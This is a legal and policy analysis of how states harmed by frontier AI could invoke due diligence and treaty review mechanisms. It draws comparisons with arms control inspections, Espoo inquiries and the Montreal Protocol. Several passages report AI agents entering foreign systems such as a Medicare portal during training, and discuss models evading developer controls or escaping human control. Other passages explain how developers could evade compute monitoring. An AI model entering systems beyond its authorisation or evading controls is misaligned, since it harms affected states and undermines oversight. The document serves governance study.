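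When a person uses a model to attack a power grid, the damage is physical but follows from the attacker's decision. The International Law Commission considered a similar problem with weapons. It reasoned that stockpiling weapons does not in itself lead to their use in war, but that the stockpile may explode by accident, and the articles cover only the risk of an accident. A June 2001 draft (International Law Commission, 2001) also said that the harm must not flow "from an intervening policy decision". The final text omits this phrase, which gives B a slight basis for arguing that the articles cover attacks like the one on the grid. But it keeps the stockpile example, which suggests that they do not.

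B could also rely on the broader duty in *Corfu Channel*, which protects the rights of other states in general. The Commission limited its articles to physical consequences, but states may still owe each other duties that the articles do not cover. Governments have argued for years about how the *Corfu Channel* duty applies online.

In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving digital technology. The Netherlands went further in 2019, calling due diligence an obligation in its own right. It said the obligation applies only when the consequences for the victim are serious, but that these need not include physical damage. Germany accepted in 2021 that due diligence applies in cyberspace. New Zealand and Israel in 2020, and the United Kingdom in 2021, were not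 persuaded that state practice had yet produced a binding rule for cyberspace.

The Dutch position would help a country that lost only data. But *Corfu Channel* concerns what a state knowingly allows, so the duty is mainly to stop a harmful operation after learning of it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an academic study of international law and cyber operations, reflects this narrower view, and its experts did not think states had a general duty to take preventive measures. The duties to assess a risk in advance and to warn other states come from environmental law. B would have to persuade A, or a court, that it may combine a definition of harm from cyber law with procedural rights from environmental law.

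### From due diligence to a review

B's argument for a review would run as follows:

1. An origin state owes other states due diligence.
2. Frontier AI development carries a risk of significant harm to other states.
3. Due diligence includes assessing that risk, notifying the states exposed to it and consulting them.
4. An affected state is therefore entitled to an independent review.

Few governments would deny that they owe some due diligence. The best objection is that the settled cases concern the environment or a state's knowledge of specific dangers, while states still disagree about a rule for cyberspace. B can answer that sea mines were not an environmental problem, and that the climate opinion shows the Court is willing to apply the rule to new and more complicated harms. This answer should be enough where people are injured, but it is less convincing where the harm is lost data.

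Proof would still be difficult. In its June draft, the International Law Commission proposed that an origin state should carry a greater burden of proving its compliance than the states complaining about it, but the final commentary does not include this proposal. It would have suited AI well, because the origin state can obtain a developer's records and the affected state usually cannot.

If B claims that frontier development in general is risky, A can object that most training runs harm nobody abroad and that experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. B would have a stronger case if it identified a particular practice, such as training agents with live internet access or testing a model's hacking skills on a network it might escape, instead of trying to have the whole industry declared hazardous. The International Law Commission decided against listing dangerous activities,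 partly because new technology would quickly make the list outdated and partly because risk depends mainly on how and where people carry out an activity. Under the commentary, A's duty includes finding out which activities under its jurisdiction are risky, so A could not escape the duty by failing to look.

*Pulp Mills* is the main support for duties to assess, notify and consult. The Court held that a state does not exercise due diligence if it plans works that might affect the river or its water quality without carrying out an environmental impact assessment. In *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, McIntyre reads the judgment as making such an assessment a requirement of customary law and linking notification to due diligence. The climate opinion also discusses risk assessment, notification and consultation as parts of due diligence.

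The 2001 articles put these duties in order. Article 7 requires the origin state to base its decision on whether to authorise an activity on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. If the assessment shows a significant risk, Article 8 requires the state to notify those likely to be affected and send them the technical information behind the assessment, which the Commission says includes the analysis as well as the raw data. The origin state must then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding. Under Article 9, either side can ask for consultations about preventive measures.

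But Uruguay's duty to notify came from a 1975 treaty that created a joint river commission. The International Court of Justice found that Uruguay should have informed this commission before granting the mills their initial environmental authorisation. Uruguay had not done so, although the commission had asked. No similar treaty specifies whom A must inform about a new model. The Court also observed that general international law does not specify what an impact assessment must contain. A six-month wait would severely restrict AI developers, who release new models every few months, especially since Article 6 requires fresh authorisation for major changes to an activity.

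I think the duties to assess and consult are still the most useful part of B's case, because they are easier to enforce than the duty to prevent harm. In *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay lost on notification, but the Court found "no conclusive evidence" that it had failed to exercise due diligence in preventing pollution from the operating mill (Cariboni, 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). Argentina could easily show that Uruguay had not followed the procedure, but proving that the mill lacked proper controls was much harder. B would likewise know whether A had notified it, but would struggle to show what happened inside the developer.

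These duties do not entail an independent review. The Commission leaves states to decide who carries out an assessment and says that operators normally do it under government guidelines. It presumes that the origin state will appoint an authority to evaluate the result, but B has no part in choosing that authority. If B has received no notice and has good reason to be worried, Article 11 allows it to request a "second look", which A carries out itself. A must explain its conclusion and, if B remains dissatisfied, consult B. If they still disagree, A may proceed, provided it takes B's interests into account. The fact-finding commission in the articles would help B only if A had already accepted it in a treaty.

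The best argument for inferring a right of review from the duty is that the duty means little if nobody outside the origin state can check compliance. That is a good reason to negotiate such a right, but it does not show that the right already exists, and *Corfu Channel* is strong evidence against it. After the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence. The Court accepted that Albania had failed in its duty to warn ships, but it also held that the British operation had violated Albanian sovereignty, even though Britain had suffered deaths and was right about the breach.

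The Court offered a partial remedy by allowing judges to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, because a victim often cannot obtain direct evidence from another state's territory. B could use its own server logs in this way if it ever got A before a court. But to get the developer's records from an unwilling origin state, B would need a treaty specifying who may open a review, who appoints the reviewers and what the developer must show them.

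B's own laws may matter during consultations. Article 10 lists factors that the two states should weigh, including the importance of the activity to the origin state, the cost of prevention and the standards that the affected state applies to comparable activities at home. A could fairly ask why it should impose controls that B does not require of its own developers. Australia's planned AI rules might therefore strengthen its position in consultations with other states, even where it cannot enforce them.

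### Specially affected states and other objectors

A state may object to a breach that has caused it no damage if the obligation was owed to a group it belongs to, such as the parties to a treaty, or to the international community as a whole. Lawyers call obligations of the latter kind *erga omnes*.

In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), Belgium argued that Senegal had failed to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture. The Court held that any party to the Convention against Torture could bring such a claim, so Belgium did not need to show a special interest. It applied the same reasoning in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), a case about the treatment of the Rohingya. Myanmar objected that The Gambia was not specially affected, unlike Bangladesh, to which hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled. The Court allowed the case to continue because all parties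 to the Genocide Convention have a common interest in preventing genocide.

These cases would matter a great deal if states agreed on an AI treaty, because another party could ask for a review when the affected state did not want to. A small country that had suffered an attack might avoid confronting the origin state, perhaps because it depended on that state for aid or for access to models. But Belgium and The Gambia both relied on treaties that Senegal and Myanmar had joined, and on clauses in them that sent disputes to the Court. An *erga omnes* obligation does not replace a state's consent to the Court's jurisdiction. For this reason, the Court declined in 1995 to decide Portugal's case against Australia over East Timor, since it would first have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not accepted its jurisdiction.

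The climate opinion may have allowed more states to object, even without a treaty. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that the Court treated states' duties to protect the climate, including the customary duty to prevent significant harm across borders, as owed to the international community as a whole. Applying this to the hospital case would be a stretch, because B's scheduling system belongs to B and isn't shared by every country as the climate is. The reasoning better fits an AI risk that threatens everyone.

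Being specially affected matters most for the remedies a state can claim. In separate articles on state responsibility, also from 2001, the Commission allows an uninjured state to demand that a breach stop and that the responsible state make reparation to the victims, but only an injured state can claim compensation for itself. According to the United Nations text of the climate opinion, specially affected or particularly vulnerable states are in principle entitled to the same remedies as other injured states.

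A compliance review could treat harmed states and other treaty parties more alike, since it produces information rather than compensation. A treaty might let any party request a review, but give the state that suffered the harm earlier access to the findings and a place in the consultations. States would then have less need to settle difficult arguments about damage before anyone had examined the evidence.

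### Four test cases

**An agent enters foreign systems during training.** The origin state is usually easy to identify, because under the 2001 articles it is the state on whose territory the training takes place. But on the known facts, Australia would struggle to show that the Medicare intrusion caused significant damage through physical consequences. It would do better to present itself as a state at risk. Under the climate opinion, the duty of prevention applies where some harm has occurred and there is a risk of further significant harm. If the developer kept training agents in the same way, the next one might disrupt a hospital or a payment system. Australia's server logs would provide the documented grounds that Article 11 requires for a request.

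**A third party misuses open weights.** A developer in A releases a model's weights, and a criminal in country C uses them to shut down hospitals in B. B is plainly affected, but it is less clear which state owes it an answer. C must not knowingly let the criminal operate from its territory, but its government may not have known. A's government can cite the weapons stockpile comparison and say that the criminal made the decision. B could reasonably reply that the comparison is flawed, because the owner of a stockpile normally guards it, while the developer gave its model to everyone. But states dealt with transfers of conventional weapons in a separate treaty, the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which requires governments to assess the risks before they authorise exports. Without something similar for AI, B has a good case for asking A what testing preceded the release, but a weak one for holding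 A responsible for the attack.

**A third country hosts the service.** Suppose the developer has its headquarters in A but runs the model in a data centre in C. Territory is the dominant link under the articles, so C has duties even if it only provided buildings and electricity. A may also have duties because it has jurisdiction over the company, and the articles require states with concurrent jurisdiction to comply individually and, where appropriate, jointly. B should not rely on the word "control" to argue that A has duties. In the commentary, the word refers to a state that exercises power over a place without legal title, as South Africa did in Namibia, and not to a company operating its servers from abroad.

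When a foreign ship passes through a coastal state's waters, the articles place the duty on the state whose flag the ship flies, because international law limits the coastal state's power over the ship. No similar limit prevents C from regulating a data centre, so C has a weaker case for the same exception. B would be wise to approach both A and C. C can inspect the machines and perhaps switch them off, while A is better placed to obtain the developer's safety records and question its staff. A definition that allowed only one origin state would let A and C each refer B to the other.

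**Every state faces a loss-of-control risk.** Some researchers fear that advanced AI systems could escape human control with catastrophic results. The articles cover a low probability of disaster and allow for more than one affected state, so the number of countries at risk does not by itself rule out B's claim. B would have to show that a properly informed observer would take the danger from a particular developer or model seriously. The International Law Commission requires more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension", partly because a request can lead to the activity being suspended. A general forecast about AI would probably not be enough, but evidence that a model had evaded its developer's controls might be.

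If B succeeds, however, nearly every other country could make the same claim. A could not consult each of them separately about every new model, and the term "affected state" would no longer distinguish some states from others. The Commission foresaw a version of this problem and suggests that when information concerns many states, they exchange it through competent international organisations instead of directly. For a risk of this kind, it would make more sense for states to authorise one body to carry out a review for all of them. They would have to create that body or empower an existing one, since the no-harm rule does neither.

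## What can set a review in motion

Even when a state counts as affected, someone must open the review. Treaties give this power to different actors, which affects which breaches reviewers examine. If only governments can request a review, they may not request one of a powerful state. Reviewers may spend much of their time on developers that did nothing wrong if a meter reading is enough to start a review.

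### Who can start a review

| Who starts it | Evidence | Who can block it | Possible form for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affected state | Grounds for suspecting a breach | A council of member states, by vote | B finds traces of a developer's agent in its server logs |
| The origin state, reporting on itself | Its own account of what went wrong | The origin state, by saying nothing | A passes a developer's incident report to B |
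| A treaty secretariat | Data and reports from member states | The member states, which define its powers | Staff notice that declared training runs do not match chip or power data |
| An expert panel | Reasons to suspect a specific risk | The authority that receives the alert | The EU's scientific panel alerts the AI Office |
| Members of the public or whistleblowers | Documents or testimony | A committee that screens complaints, or an employer that silences its staff | An engineer reports that the company skipped a safety test |
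| An automatic threshold | A measurement above an agreed limit | Nobody, once the limit is in force | A training run exceeds a computing limit, or a data centre uses power that nobody can explain |

An affected state can most directly start a review by requesting one, but treaties differ on the evidence it must provide. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state requesting a challenge inspection must supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern, which could come from almost any source. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), which has not entered into force, is stricter. According to the Centre for International Law's text of the treaty, a state must use data from the treaty's monitoring stations, technical information it lawfully gathered by its own means, such as satellites, or both. Some negotiators wanted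 to exclude a country's own intelligence because they thought it would favour states with better equipment, according to an American analysis of the treaty, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*.

B's server logs would probably meet the chemical standard. If an AI treaty copied the nuclear standard, B could not rely on a news story or a former employee's account alone. That would be a serious loss, since even the European Commission learned of some of the 2026 incidents from the press.

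An origin state may report its own failure to comply if it wants help or expects others to find out anyway. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer allows this, and also lets its secretariat raise possible failures it notices in states' reports. The test ban treaty's secretariat would collect and analyse data from around the world, but according to the American analysis, its staff may not state any conclusion about whether a country has complied.

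Whistleblowers can report what happened inside a company, which B's server logs cannot show. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a breach. A government with something to hide could watch those employees and block their messages, so the developer might have to send relevant staff on regular visits to a building the reviewers control. If every visit lasted equally long, nobody could tell who had spoken up. Reviewers could also offer rewards, and discourage false claims by paying only for claims they had confirmed independently. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblowing as one of the options closest to being ready, but they are unsure how well it would work if the developer told only a few loyal people about the breach.

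### How a council can stop a request

A government might abuse a right to request inspections to look at a rival's technology or disrupt a competitor's work. The chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties both have an elected Executive Council that can stop a request, but they use opposite voting rules, which the test ban negotiators called "red light" and "green light". Under a red-light rule, the inspection goes ahead unless the council votes against it, while a green-light rule requires a vote in favor.

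The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a "red light" procedure, in which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Convention's Executive Council votes to stop it. Stopping it requires three quarters of all Council members to vote, within 12 hours of receiving the request, that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. The Council has 41 members, according to *Executive Council*, a page by the OPCW, the organisation that runs the Convention, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes.

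The test ban treaty uses a "green light" procedure, under which an inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of the Council's 51 members voted for it within 96 hours. This means 22 members could block an inspection by abstaining or voting against it. Under both treaties, the requesting state and the accused state cannot vote. If both have seats on the Council, fewer members can vote, but the required number of votes stays the same.

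| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody votes | The inspection goes ahead | The request fails |
| Allies who can block the request | 31, all voting against it | 22, who need only abstain |
| Allies who can save the request | 11, who need only abstain | 30, all voting for it |
| Allies who can block it if both disputing states have seats | 31 | 20 |
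| Allies who can save it if both disputing states have seats | 9 | 30 |

The regional distribution of seats shows how much easier it is to block an inspection under the test ban treaty than in the chemical Council. Suppose each regional group voted as a bloc, which real groups often do not. The three largest groups in the chemical Council hold 28 seats, or 29 with a seat that rotates between two regions, so they could not stop an inspection on their own. Under the test ban treaty, Eastern Europe (seven seats), the Middle East and South Asia (seven), and South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East (eight) could together block a request by abstaining.

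A red light would therefore be much better for B. If A supplied AI services to much of the world, it might easily persuade 22 governments to abstain. Persuading 31 to declare within half a day that B's complaint about its hospitals was frivolous would be far harder. A would prefer the opposite, and the test ban negotiations suggest that many states do too. Some wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, and negotiators compromised on 30.

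Whether a review begins can also depend on who sits on the council. Ukrinform's *Ukraine elected to OPCW Executive Council, Russia fails again* reported that Russia had failed for the third consecutive time to win a seat on the chemical weapons council. Without a seat, Russia cannot vote to protect an ally from inspection, though it could not have voted on an inspection of its own territory anyway. The test ban treaty makes nuclear powers less likely to be excluded, because at least a third of each region's seats go to states chosen mainly for their nuclear capabilities or their contribution to monitoring and the budget. A similar rule for AI would give seats to the countries with the largest developers. Those countries are also the most likely targets of requests, but they might refuse to join without such a rule.

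The test ban treaty also changes from a green light, where members must vote to proceed, to a red light, where they must vote to stop, during an inspection. Inspectors must report within 25 days, and their work continues unless a majority of all members, 26, votes to end it. Drilling for samples requires 26 votes in favour. An AI treaty could likewise require a separate vote for more intrusive access. The first vote might let reviewers read logs and interview staff, and they would need a second to examine source code.

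A council can also discourage abuse by reviewing a request after the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, considers whether that state should pay some of the cost. This is fairer to a state with an urgent complaint than a long examination beforehand, though a small country might still worry about having to pay.

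The deadlines are short because some traces of a nuclear explosion fade quickly, and the test ban negotiators did not want consultations to delay the council's decision. AI records can disappear too. Baker and colleagues suggest that, to protect confidential data, developers might keep some of the information needed for verification for only a few days if nobody has found a discrepancy. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the Medicare incident in its records. If it had kept those records for only a few days, there might have been little left to find. A request for review should therefore oblige the origin state to preserve the relevant records at once, even if the council later rejects the request.

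### What a false alarm rate does to a signal

Council members voting on a request need to know how strong its evidence is. When breaches are rare, even an accurate statistical signal, such as unusual power use, can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers carry out 200 large training runs in a year and 1% of the runs break the rules. A monitoring system catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 2% of the compliant runs.

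- Two runs break the rules and 198 comply.
- The system flags 90% of the two breaches, or 1.8 on average.
- It also flags 2% of the 198 compliant runs, or 3.96 on average.
- It therefore flags 5.76 runs in total, and 1.8 divided by 5.76 is about 31%.

About two in three flagged runs are compliant, although the system wrongly flags only 2% of compliant runs. This share depends heavily on how common breaches are. If 10% of runs broke the rules, about 83% of flagged runs would be real breaches.

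With the original numbers, the signal is good enough to start a clarification. The treaty body would send about six letters a year, and an innocent developer would lose some staff time. The signal is a poor basis for sending inspectors automatically, because about two-thirds of the developers they visited would be innocent. Inspectors would also see confidential work at each developer and probably lose the support of the governments involved. An inspection might still make sense at a 31% chance of guilt if the suspected breach could cause a disaster and the developer had no convincing explanation.

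Requiring a run to fail a second check as well would considerably raise the share of flagged runs that are real breaches, to about 95% if the second check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes. It would also raise the share of breaches missed from 10% to 19%. Reviewers would need separate evidence for the second check, such as staff interviews or chip purchase records, because a dishonest developer could lie in its answer to a letter.

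Baker and colleagues explain how an honest developer could trigger a false alarm. Reviewers could meter how long the developer's chips ran, estimate how much computing the chips could have done in that time, and require the developer to account for all of it. They would assume that the developer used the chips efficiently, because a low estimate would let a more efficient developer hide the surplus. If they assumed that the chips reached 50% of their theoretical maximum but the developer managed only 40%, a fifth of the estimated computing would appear to be missing, even though nothing was hidden. Reviewers could reduce this problem by basing their estimate on what developers achieve in practice, or by helping the developer use its chips more efficiently.

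When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then opening a focused investigation if doubts remain. In extreme cases, reviewers might demand that the developer switch off some of its computers while they investigate.

### The case for automatic triggers

The best argument for automatic triggers is that B may be unwilling to accuse a state whose AI services it depends on. An automatic trigger would start the review without anyone having to accuse A.

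*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and proposes a new international body that would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports, cloud computing use and data that companies volunteer. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. The paper argues that states have historically not called for challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power. None of its three main findings tests this claim, but the claim fits the incentives an affected state would face.

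Data from Andersson Sundén and colleagues support continuous monitoring. Inspectors working for an international institution used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom states sent to check each other. Much of the AI data would still come from national agencies, and the states being watched might try to obstruct them. The test ban treaty, which is multilateral, already forbids its parties to interfere with national monitoring, although Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that a multilateral treaty protecting it would be new because all the examples in their data are bilateral.

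The test ban treaty is also the closest model for an automatic trigger, and it suggests that states would resist one. They planned a network of 337 monitoring facilities that can detect a suspicious explosion without any state making an accusation, but they did not let the network or the secretariat start an inspection. A government must request one and win 30 votes. Nuclear explosions are rare and fairly easy to recognise, so if states would not accept an automatic trigger for them, they are unlikely to accept one for unusual patterns in a data centre.

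They would have some good reasons to refuse. A government that signs an AI treaty cannot predict which of its companies will cross the threshold in five years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so the treaty body would have to revise the threshold often. Whoever controlled the revisions could decide which countries faced inspections, and states would probably fight over that power as they fought over the vote.

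Developers could also try to avoid triggering a review by splitting a training run between several data centres to stay below a computing limit. Baker and colleagues add that reviewers may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and that a developer might disguise extra computing so that its power use looks normal.

The strongest objection is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and no one can tell which from their electricity use. Thresholds based on computing power suit rules about computing itself, such as a duty to declare every large training run. They probably would not have caught the agent in the Medicare portal, because searching websites and running a few commands need not use an unusual amount of power.

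A sensible compromise would be to let an automatic signal trigger a request for clarification and leave inspections to a red-light vote. The secretariat would send the request, so B would not have to accuse A. A would not have to accept inspectors because of a meter reading alone, but B or any other party could cite a poor answer from A in a request for inspection.

### How an affected state finds out

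When harm leaves no trace in power or chip data, B has to notice the damage itself or hear about it from someone else, as Australia eventually did from OpenAI. Even if B notices an intrusion, it may not be able to tell from its logs whether a person or an AI agent was responsible, or which company ran the agent.

Developers often know about a breach, but they have largely been free not to disclose it. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide at the time whether to notify victims.

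The origin state may know little more than B does. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that bills to require it have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but does not require them to notify regulators. China's government has broad power over technology companies, but several agencies share oversight. Lee and Hedlin conclude that companies in neither country currently supply the information an international warning system would need.

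The United States and China are trying to set up a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that a direct line would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. This is self-reporting by the origin state. It would not help an affected third country unless the United States or China chose to pass on the warning.

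The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare intrusion would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Australia's rapid review was closer to Triolo's view, asking the government to consider reporting that covers "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", whether or not they caused serious harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

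A threshold based on behaviour is better for starting a review than one based on damage. Neither the developer nor B may know the full damage in the first few days, and an incident in which an agent reads only harmless files may still show that the developer's controls would fail in a hospital. A behaviour threshold would produce many more reports, including trivial ones, so most should lead to no more than a request for clarification.

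How much mandatory reporting helps B depends on who receives the reports. If only A's law requires them, B receives them only if A passes them on, and A may prefer to protect its developer. If B requires reports directly, as Australia plans to do, it can enforce the duty only against companies it has some power over. A treaty could solve both problems by requiring developers to report to their own government and an international secretariat at the same time. The secretariat would then alert every state whose systems were involved.

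A reporting duty would also give developers a reason to avoid looking for problems, since they cannot report what they have not found. The rules would therefore need to require developers to search their agents' records regularly. And if every report led straight to an inspection, developers might interpret the reporting threshold as narrowly as they could. A better approach would be to start by asking for clarification when a developer reports promptly, and to move faster towards inspection when it does not.

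Missing reports could become one of the most useful triggers for a review. If B traced an intrusion to a developer's agent and had received no report of it, B could ask for a review of when the developer found out and whether it missed the reporting deadline, without first proving that the developer's safety measures were inadequate. Reviewers should be able to answer both questions from the developer's internal records, without seeing the model's weights or source code.

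## Consensus-based review: consultation, joint inquiry and compliance committees

A request for review can also lead to consultation, a joint inquiry or a compliance committee, all much milder than an inspection. In two well-known environmental disputes, these procedures produced clear findings against the origin state, but construction went ahead. An AI version would also have to be much faster, because a training run can finish before the experts are appointed.

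### How a joint inquiry works

The Espoo Convention is a 1991 treaty under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It requires states to assess the cross-border effects of certain large projects, such as nuclear power stations and major waterways, before approving them. The origin state must notify any state that the project is likely to affect significantly, send it the assessment, and consult it about alternatives and ways to reduce the damage. The origin state must take the results into account when deciding whether to approve the project, but the affected state cannot veto it.

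An origin state could avoid the ordinary procedure by deciding that its project will not harm anyone abroad. But under Article 3(7), a state that has received no notice and believes that a listed project will significantly affect it can ask the origin state for enough information to discuss the question. If the two states agree that significant harm is likely, the ordinary procedure begins. If they disagree, either can put the question to an inquiry commission, a small panel of experts, unless they agree on another method. The origin state cannot refuse, because it accepted this procedure when it joined the Convention.

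Appendix IV explains how to form the commission. Each state appoints one scientific or technical expert, and the two experts choose a president from outside both countries. If A stays away, the process continues without it:

1. A has one month to appoint its expert after the secretariat notifies it of the request.
2. If A does not, B can turn to UNECE's Executive Secretary, who has two months to choose the president.
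3. The president gives A one more month to appoint an expert.
4. If A still does nothing, the Executive Secretary fills the empty seat within another two months.

A can therefore delay the commission by about six months, but cannot prevent it. The commission then has two months to give its opinion and can extend this by up to two more, so even a hostile origin state should face an opinion within about ten months. The commission decides only whether the project is likely to cause significant harm across the border, not whether A broke the treaty. Its opinion is advisory, but if the commission finds such harm likely, A owes B the notice and consultation it withheld.

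Article 19 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles also lets one state insist on an inquiry, but the two procedures differ in ways that would matter to B.

| | Espoo inquiry | Article 19 fact-finding |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether a listed project is likely to cause significant harm abroad | Any dispute about the meaning or application of the articles |
| When a state can demand it | Once the two states disagree about the likely harm | After six months without agreement on how to settle the dispute |
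| If the origin state stays away | A UN official appoints an expert in its place | The UN Secretary-General can appoint a single commissioner |
| Time limit for the report | Two months, or four with an extension | None |
| Duty to give the experts evidence | Both states must supply all relevant documents | No express duty |
| Which states it binds | Parties to the Convention | None, unless a treaty adopts it |

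The Espoo procedure is better for B in most respects, but an Espoo commission could decide only whether harm was likely. An Article 19 commission could examine whether A had supervised the developer properly. B would want a commission with that broader mandate and Espoo's deadlines.

B would also want a right of entry, which neither procedure expressly provides. Under Article 33 of the 1997 UN Watercourses Convention, however, states in a dispute must give a fact-finding commission the information it requires and, on request, let it enter their territory and inspect relevant facilities. Some governments have therefore already accepted such a clause, although they have more secrets to protect at a data centre than at a dam.

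### The Bystroe Canal, 2004 to 2006

Romania was the first state to take a dispute through an Espoo inquiry. It objected to a shipping canal that Ukraine was digging through the Danube Delta, a protected wetland that the two countries share with Moldova. Ukraine wanted a deep-water route to the Black Sea as an alternative to two routes through Romania. According to the book chapter *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms*, Ukraine told Romania about the project in 2002 but did not supply the information that the Convention required, and completed its environmental assessment only after work had begun.

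On 26 May 2004, Romania complained to the Espoo Implementation Committee, a group of eight states that examines whether others have complied with the convention. It also asked for an inquiry. According to a factsheet by the conservation group WWF, the inquiry commission was set up in June 2005, after Romania and Ukraine had negotiated. That month, Ukraine's environment minister announced that construction of the canal would pause until the fish had finished spawning. On 10 July 2006, the commission's three experts unanimously concluded that the first phase of the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border, and that the second would cause more. RFE/RL (2006) reported that the canal would destroy nesting sites of unique bird colonies and nursery areas for fish.

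Romania had waited just over two years for this answer. According to WWF's dates, the commission itself took about 13 months, more than three times the limit in Appendix IV.

Despite the finding, a dredger returned on 4 November 2006 to clear silted-up stretches of the canal, according to *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006), an article by the International Commission for the Protection of the Danube River. Romania filed a second complaint in January 2007, this time supported by the experts' report. In December, Ukraine made its final decision to go ahead with the second phase.

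The parties to the Convention met in Bucharest in May 2008 and found Ukraine in breach. They decided to issue a formal caution unless Ukraine stopped the works and repealed its December decision. Ukraine did not do so, and the caution took effect on 31 October. Full-scale work on the second phase began in 2010. More than a decade later, the caution remained in force, and the parties were still telling Ukraine that each new round of dredging was a further breach.

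The procedure had more effect on Ukraine's laws. The committees under the Espoo and Aarhus conventions kept asking for reform, a consultant reviewed the legislation, and the EU paid for some of the help. In 2016, Ukraine adopted a law on environmental assessment that gives the public a hearing. *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms* counts this as a significant result but observes that the committees focused more on whether Ukraine had followed the right procedure than on whether the canal was compatible with the treaties' aims. A similar process in the hospital case might lead A to adopt a decent law on testing AI models, but the developer would probably have trained several new models by then.

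The Espoo committee also dismissed an early warning from a Ukrainian environmental group because the committee's mandate did not cover information from the public. The group had complained in 2003, before construction started and a year before Romania did. The Aarhus committee later accepted a complaint from the same group. An AI treaty should accept complaints from the public, as the Aarhus committee did, since volunteers found the OpenAI agents' posts on the German wiki before any government raised them.

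### The Astravets nuclear plant

Belarus accepted that its planned nuclear plant at Astravets, about 50 kilometres from the Lithuanian capital Vilnius, required cross-border consultation. Lithuania thought Belarus had carried out the consultation badly, and complained to the Implementation Committee in 2011, about two years before construction of the first reactor began.

In their first decision, in June 2014, the parties found that Belarus had not complied with the Convention when it started building the plant (Mitev, 2014, *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention*). They asked Belarus to take Lithuania's comments into account and to request an independent assessment from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their next meeting, in Minsk, Belarus, in 2017, ended without a new decision on the plant (Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ostrovets in the focus of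 the Meeting of the Espoo Convention Parties*). It took the parties until February 2019 to find that Belarus had failed to justify its choice of site.

The plant began supplying electricity in November 2020. The parties reaffirmed the breach the following month and again on 15 December 2023, as Lithuania's Ministry of Environment (2023) announced in *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations*. By then both reactors were running. Lithuania had waited about three years for the first finding and nearly eight for the finding about the site, and construction had continued throughout. The Espoo Convention Implementation Committee has since followed the case through annual reports from both governments, which also comment on each other's reports.

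After the 2019 decision, Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) objected that the committee had never explained what information was missing, that the Convention did not define "sufficient" information, and that Belarus had been unable to comment officially on the claims. Belarus had an obvious interest in discrediting the committee, but an undefined standard of sufficiency would be a real problem for AI, where experts disagree even more about how much testing is enough. A treaty could reduce the problem by listing what a notice must contain, so that a committee could check a document against the list without judging what good safety practice is.

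The findings did give Lithuania a better argument for using its own powers. In The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity* (2019), Lithuanians presented the decision as proof that their country was right to refuse the plant's electricity. If B banned a developer's models from its hospitals, it could likewise cite a committee's finding, which would make the ban harder for A to dismiss as protectionism.

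Bystroe and Astravets probably make consultation look worse than it is, because states take a dispute to an inquiry or a committee after ordinary consultation has failed. A project that a government quietly changed after a neighbour's letter would not appear in these records. But B would most need a review when A was unwilling to change anything, and Espoo has a poor record of stopping the work in that situation.

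### Help and pressure under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a standing committee that deals with breaches every year. The parties elect ten states to it for two-year terms, with seats spread across the world's regions, and it normally meets twice a year. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), a case can reach the committee in three ways:

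- A state can submit its concerns about another state, with supporting information. The secretariat forwards them within two weeks, the accused state normally has three months to reply, and the committee receives the file within six months of the submission.
- The secretariat can question a state about a possible breach that it notices while preparing its own report. If the state does not answer or the matter remains unresolved, the secretariat informs the committee.
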